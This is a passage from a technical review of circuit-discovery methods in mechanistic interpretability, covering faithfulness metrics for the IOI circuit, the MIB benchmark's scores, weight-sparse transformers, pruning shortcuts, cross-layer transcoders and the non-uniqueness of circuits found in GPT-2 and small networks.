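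The full model passes all three tests, although it contains a smaller circuit that also passes them. The minimality formula tests one node at a time, and removing either +1 or −1 alone does great damage. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin argue that researchers should therefore test groups of nodes, but this requires many more tests. The result also depends on how researchers divide the model into nodes. If they treat +1 and −1 as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so the full model is no longer minimal.

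Constant nodes like these don't cause this problem if the researcher replaces activations with their averages instead of zeros, because the average of a constant is the constant itself. But two nodes whose outputs vary and cancel could still cause it, for example if the researcher measures performance by accuracy.

Uit de Bos and Arcuschin's other main example is backup heads, which do little unless other heads fail. The completeness formula requires a circuit to include all of them, and they think one can argue for or against this. Whether to include backup heads depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of how GPT-2 normally chooses "Tom" can leave them out, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about them.

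### How the test changes the score

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the circuit the same and varied the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from one other prompt instead of averages | Lower, though for edges the difference may be chance |
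| Ablate at every token position instead of the ones the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average activations | Higher |
| Use prompts where the right name comes second instead of first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the test that best fits their claim ablates connections separately at each position. In that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This is a worse result than a score of 87%, because it suggests that the circuit omits something that normally weakens this effect.

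The order of averaging can matter even with two prompts. Suppose that the full model's logit gaps are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues average the gaps first, which amounts to dividing one sum by the other:

$$\frac{4 + 1.5}{4 + 0.5} = \frac{5.5}{4.5} \approx 1.22$$

Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{1.5}{0.5}\right) = 2.0$$

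The same circuit therefore scores 122% or 200%. The mean of ratios is higher because the model's gap on the second prompt was small, so a difference of 1 is large relative to it. If the model's gap were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, that prompt alone would score 20,000%. This probably explains why Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

The ratio of sums has a different weakness because errors on different prompts can cancel. If the circuit's gaps were 3 and 1.5, the ratio would be 1, although the circuit would be wrong by 1 on both prompts. Reporting the average absolute error across prompts would reveal this. Cancellation is a practical concern for the IOI circuit because its scores on individual prompts varied widely even when the average looked good.

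Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should ablate edges when they test a circuit defined by edges, and should ablate position by position when the circuit is defined at certain positions. Other choices change the task. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that produce it. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

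This is true even when researchers know exactly how a model works. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting that edge to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge is part of the correct circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier comparison had tested three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used values from other prompts, and found mistakes in all three. The methods made no mistakes when tested against the circuit that matched their own kind of ablation.

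### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this question into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about an even chance of doing better than the other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
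- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the original model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it. They required it to matter more than at least 90% of such edges.

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits of a chosen size. The *partial necessity* test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

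They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with a later year, and the docstring circuit completes Python documentation. The last column of the table compares removing each circuit with removing random circuits of the same size from anywhere in the model.

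| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, because the paper reports a pass in the main text and a failure in the appendix. All four circuits from trained models passed an easier version of the partial necessity test, in which the random circuits were drawn only from parts of the model outside the circuit.

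The IOI and induction circuits fail the equivalence test by a wide margin. An equivalent circuit would do better than the model on about half of the prompts, but the IOI circuit did better on 24% and the induction circuit on 3%. However, the test ignores the size of the differences. The invented circuit has gaps of 3 and 1.5 where the model has 4 and 0.5, and it would still pass because it does better on exactly half of the prompts.

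Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes when researchers fail to find a difference or a relationship, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction dataset had only 40 passages of text. The induction circuit's measured dependence, rounded to three decimals, matched that of the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed the independence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss real differences.

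On sufficiency, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it contains all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit is

$$0.9^{1041} \approx 2 \times 10^{-48}$$

The random circuits were therefore almost certain to lack something needed for the task. Shi and colleagues built theirs from random paths, so the exact probability would differ, but a random circuit is still unlikely to match one with many edges.

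The minimality failures show that the published greater-than and IOI circuits were larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

### Faithfulness across many sizes

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes instead of one. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each circuit it computes

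$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the logit of the right answer and the logit of the answer to a *counterfactual* prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Activations outside the circuit take the values they have on the counterfactual prompt.

The empty circuit therefore gives the counterfactual answer. In the agreement example, suppose the model's gap between "are" and "is" is 4 for "The keys to the cabinet" and −4 for "The key to the cabinet". A circuit with a gap of 3.6 on the first prompt would score $7.6/8$, or 95%, instead of the earlier 90%. A circuit with no preference between the two words would score 50%, so a middling score can mean that the circuit doesn't do the task at all.

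If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, MIB's two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how strongly circuits favour the right answer, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the model's own preference in either direction, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits score 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5.

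CMD is better suited to testing whether a circuit does what the model does, although it has critics too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can get a worse CMD by correctly identifying components that work against the right answer. These components have strong effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair for small circuits that contain the opposing components without enough of the helpful ones. But the full model contains both, and an explanation that leaves out the negative name movers misses part of what GPT-2 does.

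### Current results on MIB

The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) topped the official leaderboard in September 2026. Its average score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component. At each training step it draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components and replaces the rest with counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit gap in favour of the right answer.

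A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes and tasks, these circuits scored 5.6 times as high as the full model on MIB's scale. Because the average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of the average from 1,

$$\text{CMD} \ge |\text{CPR} - 1|$$

so the average CMD of the same circuits must be at least 4.6. Putting components in a random order gives a CMD of about 0.7. The leading circuits are very good at producing the right answer, but they are further from the model's behaviour than random ones.

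Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, and that a random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They propose a measure called *compactness*, which counts how often a circuit favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. Compactness doesn't reward overshooting, but a circuit that favours the right answer far more strongly than the model does can still get full marks.

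The leaderboard's two scores can also come from different circuits. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the standard procedure ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, and by their absolute scores for CMD. This explains some results that would be impossible if both scores came from the same circuit. The table gives scores for GPT-2 on the IOI task from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which used a private set of test prompts.

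| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods' edge scores | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG with improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 |

No single set of circuits could have a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03.

The improved selection method discards edges whose estimated effects change sign between samples of prompts, and controls the share of edges with positive effects. It had some of the best CMD scores in the competition, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that RelP, a later method they used to find neuron circuits, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a method that corrects for how the gradient changes between prompts. This method beat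 both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

Even an excellent CMD is little evidence that a method's small circuits are faithful. Suppose a method's circuits have zero faithfulness up to 2% of the edges, improve linearly to full faithfulness at 5% and stay there. The CMD is then about $0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035$, close to the scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, this method's circuits would have zero faithfulness at any size up to 650 edges.

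*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages faithfulness over a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so that sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 10% to 100%. It also caps faithfulness at 1. In one comparison, a method whose smallest circuits worked scored 0.76 on this measure, and a method whose circuits did nothing at sizes below about 1% scored 0.59. The second method did better on both CPR and CMD.

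They also tested circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, using whole heads and MLPs as nodes. Its CMD averaged about 0.92 over the 12 combinations, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. But Matryoshka Attribution did better on their logarithmic score because its circuits became faithful at smaller sizes. A researcher could reasonably prefer either method, depending on whether they want to match the strength of the model's preference or find the fewest components that produce the right answer.

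None of these scores compares a circuit with the true one, because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, there is no established way to find the true circuit in an ordinary transformer. MIB includes some artificial models with known circuits, and the methods rank differently on those. A version of EAP that uses average activations recovered the known circuits better than EAP-IG did (0.78 against 0.71), although its CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 was far worse (0.29 against 0.03). These results come from different models, so they don't prove that CMD is misleading, but a good CMD evidently doesn't guarantee good recovery.

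### Removing the circuit

Besides faithfulness, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure *kill*, which is what the model loses when they ablate only the circuit. Because a circuit may contain heads that are needed for many tasks, they subtract the average damage to other tasks from *kill* to get a score called *net*.

Backup heads make removal hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activations of the IOI name movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. These numbers would lead a researcher to conclude that the backups contribute most. But when the team held later heads at their normal values in part of the tests, so that those heads could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

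JuntaLearner uses this idea by scoring sets of heads together. In tests on 15 combinations of model and task, its default version beat Matryoshka Attribution on kill in 12 and on net in 13, but lost on faithfulness in eight. Matryoshka Attribution trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner trains by ablating the circuit, so each tends to do well on the measure that resembles its training. Ablating heads one at a time did nearly as well as JuntaLearner on average, which suggests that interactions between heads mattered less on these tasks than one might expect from the IOI example.

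The net score showed a problem that circuit size and faithfulness would not. On the language model Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It often chose the same heads for different tasks, so removing the heads chosen for one task did more damage to the others.

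## What happened when small circuits became the goal

The circuits in the last two sections came mostly from ordinary models, trained only to predict text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead tried to train models that would have small circuits. Circuit size was their main measure of interpretability, so later work on their method gives a good idea of what can go wrong when researchers optimise for small circuits.

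### Models with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

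They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. A circuit that gave the right token a probability of 86% on every prompt would have this loss, because $-\ln 0.86 \approx 0.15$. They trained an on-off switch for every node to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, and froze the switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training data. A node here is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one coordinate of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.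 They ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings for it.

Their interpretability metric is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in each task's circuit. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 1,000, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505. Halving either circuit lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion, so one large circuit can't dominate the result.

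On this metric, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depends on at least some of the circuit's nodes. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Longer training tended to improve a model's predictions but make its circuits larger.

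### Two circuits in detail

The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day explaining each circuit by hand. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. The last position in the string attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark. Fixing the head's query at one value across all the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero, so the query seems to be constant.

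The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in the whole model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The explanation doesn't cover the other 32, through which the same components may affect other tasks.

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects open brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold and promotes two closing brackets if the average is above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. But if the list has two open brackets among 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1, so the model should predict only one closing bracket, which is wrong.

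Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. They also got the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before it. Like the errors that Wang and colleagues predicted from the IOI circuit, these mistakes are much better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size or loss. The two mistakes support different parts of the explanation, because a model that added up brackets instead of averaging them would make the mistake caused by the comment but not the one caused by a long list.

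The size of this circuit is harder to determine. Gao and colleagues report 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they reached those counts by removing some components by hand and rescaling others to compensate. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simplified description also leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more.

The researchers call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied circuits by hand. They acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standard of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that replaces the activations a researcher considers irrelevant with values from other, randomly chosen inputs instead of with averages.

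### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, then in Anthropic's fellows programme, published a replication that gives good reason to take these caveats seriously. Drori trained similar sparse models on short, simple stories and studied three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, even though Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

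Drori then changed the pronoun task into a nonsense one, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, "when Leo went home," should continue with "is". The model had no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with a loss below 0.05. The real task took about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But there is no obvious size above which researchers should distrust a circuit, and 30 nodes is small by the field's standards.

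A circuit for the real pronoun task left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. The circuit has none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the search kept only value nodes that are strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere. Someone who studied only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

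Some nodes also functioned differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node detected questions after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. A node could therefore have a high monosemanticity score in the pruned circuit without having the same meaning in the full model.

The last problem concerned generalisation. A typical simplified IOI prompt is "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The prompts that Drori used for pruning always paired a male name with a female name, so a model could find the right pronoun from either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model got 81% of these prompts right, so it must mostly follow that rule.

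Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. These circuits were small and accurate on the original prompts, but they followed a rule the model doesn't use.

Ablating the circuit to see whether the model needs it might not reveal any of this, because a node can be essential to the model and still do something different in the circuit. Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't take the results as evidence against sparse training. Drori's own choices show how easily the problem arises. Early in the project, Drori switched from replacing activations with averages to replacing them with zeros because zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a circuit for choosing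 a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes.

### Why pruned circuits can be too small

Part of the explanation is *layer normalisation*. At several points, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose 30 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she", for a total of 3. If the whole stream has a size of 10, the signal after normalisation is 0.3. A circuit that keeps only three of these nodes adds a total of 0.3, but if ablating everything else shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the signal after normalisation is still 0.3. The circuit then gives the same answer as the full model while using a tenth of the nodes.

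Drori checked this by fixing the divisors at their values in the full model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the simplified IOI task, the change made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the only problem.

A small circuit can also pass the test because errors cancel out. A search over thousands of nodes may find a set whose removal causes errors in opposite directions, so the model still gives the right answer. This works because the test always ablates everything outside the circuit at once.

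Researchers who study how to split a model's weights into simpler components have proposed ablating a different random subset of the nodes outside the circuit in each test, and requiring the circuit to work whichever nodes remain. This would make it hard for a circuit to depend on a lucky cancellation, and would remove the need to fix the divisors. In a stricter version, a second, adversarial search looks for the subset whose ablation does the most harm. If the subset could change with every prompt, this search might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the researchers require one ablation scheme for a whole batch of prompts.

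Either version could accept the circuit that uses the second person's gender, since both rules give the same answer on every prompt in the pruning set. Detecting the error requires prompts on which the two rules give different answers.

### Fewer weights without fewer nodes

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) asked whether just deleting weights from an existing model makes its circuits simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a vision transformer, and then retrained the rest to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to the class.

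The search accounted for several of the problems above. It prevented normalisation from dividing by less than it would in the full model. It also trained each circuit to match the model's decisions, including the wrong ones, because a circuit trained on the correct labels can score better by correcting the model's mistakes. Zhang then compared circuits only at equal faithfulness.

Circuits in the pruned models contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the original. Pruning would cause about this much reduction even if a circuit kept exactly the same nodes, because removing 70% of the weights everywhere leaves 3.3 times fewer, and removing 90% leaves 10 times fewer. When Zhang counted nodes, the pruned circuits were no smaller, with an average of 15.6–15.9% of the model's 74,160 nodes, compared with 15.0% for the original.

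The slight increase in circuit size is less certain than the lack of a decrease. The increase disappeared for one of two models when Zhang replaced ablated activations with values from other images instead of averages. For one pruned model, giving the search all the images of the class first, instead of shuffling the images, changed the difference from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned circuits could look smaller than the original ones.

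The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. In a model damaged by pruning and not retrained, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's original circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Damage was measured by the probability of the right class and summed over classes.

This matters for the 16-fold result because Gao and colleagues also counted weights. If 10 nodes feed into 10 others, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse model might have 12, so some of the reduction could come from sparser connections between a similar number of nodes. That probably doesn't explain all of it. Drori found fewer nodes on most tasks, though with the same kind of search that produced the misleading circuits. Zhang suggests that training with few weights can organise a model's computation around them, whereas pruning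 after training removes weights from a computation that already exists.

There may be a way to get small circuits from existing models with less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between the two matrices becomes a unit with few inputs and outputs. When the replacements for parts of the model were equally good, this method usually needed to keep fewer edges than rival methods to preserve a behaviour, and to remove fewer to destroy it. The largest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B.

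Most of these experiments replace one matrix at a time, so the units receive the same input in the circuit as they do without pruning. They therefore can't change roles the way Drori's nodes did. But each circuit explains only one matrix's part in the behaviour.

It is also unclear how much a sparse model's circuits reveal about a dense model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds to predict the next step of a proof. Different extraction methods generally found larger circuits under the same training conditions. But the main groups of connections in the dense model's circuits barely overlapped with those in a model with 75% of its weights set to zero. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random selection. Two models can run the same algorithm on different components, so low overlap doesn't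 rule out a shared mechanism. The long-list mistake that Gao and colleagues found in both kinds of model is some evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Deep computations rewritten as shallow ones

Some tools learn features in a way that favors small circuits. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can replace the MLP with it and trace how one feature affects another. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later MLP. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, the circuit has to include it only once.

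*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a drawback using a small network with hand-set weights. The network computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer checks each condition, and its second checks that both hold. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its output perfectly, but none of the transcoder's second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of them corresponded to the four input combinations for which the answer is "true".

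The resulting circuit goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, but the real network takes two steps and can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. Transcoders that wrote only to their own layers kept both steps.

The shortcut adds little to the usual training penalties, which rise with each active feature but much less when a feature writes to additional layers. In one common version, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have lengths totaling 9.

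The evidence from real language models is more tentative because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two tools also produced different circuits for how Gemma-2-2B completes a line of the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer circuit included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active in unrelated texts. Changing their activations made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer circuit had no equivalent features and made the completion look like pure memorisation. The intervention supports the per-layer circuit, at least on whether general verb features affect the answer.

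The effect was milder in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B to 360 active features per token, distributed freely over 36 layers. The third layer got 13.8 features, well above the average of 10, although early layers are easy to reconstruct. But most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, got 12 to 14, so the computation had not simply moved into the first few layers.

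Zhuo and colleagues assess circuits partly by how much of the computation goes through features instead of reconstruction errors. This measure can't detect the problem in the hand-built network, because the network's lookup table makes no reconstruction errors and would get a perfect score.

### Whether single weights are interpretable

The best independent evidence for sparse models comes from tests that don't involve pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single MLP weights to zero, one at a time, in otherwise intact models. They recorded where the predictions changed most and had a language model write short Python functions to describe those places. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

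The researchers tested each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function applied. Suppose removing the weight entirely raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the function applies reduces the increase to 0.0001. The function then accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also tested restoring the weight only where the function did not apply. A function passes if the first test recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second recovers at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of all token positions, because a function that applied everywhere would otherwise pass.

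The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed each test on text the language model hadn't seen. The stricter test required a reliably good average over ten samples of text.

| Model | One new sample | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

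The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the more generous figures. The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture. On the stricter test, about six times as many weights passed in the sparse model as in the other. Some of this difference could be because individual weights matter more in a sparse model, which makes their effects easier to measure. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, sparse models still did better.

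These results avoid the main problems with pruned circuits, because the rest of the model stays in place and no search rewards small size, but they support a fairly limited claim. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test, and the functions that passed describe when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. The percentages also changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

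Some weights may fail only because the functions are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while it is still inside a string. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, because that token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. A function that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83 and passed. A weight that depends on something further back would still fail, even if a person could describe its role in a few words.

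## Whether the same circuit is found again

A small, faithful circuit is *the* circuit for a task only if no other circuit meets the same standard. Whether the search would return the same circuit from new data is a separate question. A search can be repeatable even when the circuit isn't unique. In the earlier example of a model with a direct and an indirect route for the plural mark, a search that always tests the direct edge first will return the indirect route every time. Conversely, a model might have only one good circuit, which a noisy search misses in a different way on each run.

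Researchers usually compare two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a second search on the verb agreement model returns the same five edges, except that M1 to output replaces H3 to output. The two circuits share four edges and have six distinct edges in total, so $J = 4/6 \approx 0.67$, although each circuit contains 80% of the other's edges.

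The index also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits that each keep a share $p$ of the edges have an index of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.015 if they keep 3% of the edges and 0.54 if they keep 70%. If a 10-edge circuit contains all of a 5-edge one, the index is only 0.5.

### Perfect circuits in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for every possible circuit to be checked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When run alone, 85 of its subnetworks gave the right answer every time.

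They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 readings that were consistent from layer to layer. A neuron can have more than one reading because the gate depends on which activations count as "true". For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It reads as OR if the threshold for "true" is 0.5, and as AND if the threshold is 1.5.

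They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps. They counted a match as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

These totals exaggerate the number of competing explanations. A perfect circuit may stay perfect with a harmless edge added, and the count of 85 treats the two versions as different circuits. The AND and OR readings also each describe only part of the same graded signal. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits didn't single out one explanation.

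The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

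Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task in GPT-2 small. They trained an on-off switch for every edge to find an IOI circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits had indices of 0.05 to 0.11 and accuracies above 91%.

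Suppose 100 edges each add 0.1 to the logit gap between two names, and a circuit passes if its gap is at least 3. Any 30 of these edges are enough, so two passing circuits may share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind under simplifying assumptions. In this example, neither circuit is a good account of the model, because all 100 edges contribute when the model runs normally.

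Their claim that the circuits have no essential core is less convincing. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every IOI circuit. Each circuit kept only about 3% of the model's edges, so we would expect no edge to appear in all 20 by chance. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Removing the first circuit of the original pair from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, although this left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect it to keep working, unless the other remaining edges interfered with it.

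Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, and the smaller circuit still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of an attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of names it attends to. The circuit has no query or key edges, so the head can't pick out a particular name. It probably attends equally to every word and lowers the repeated name's logit most because that name occurs twice. This would give the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues described, much like the shortcut in Drori's pronoun circuit.

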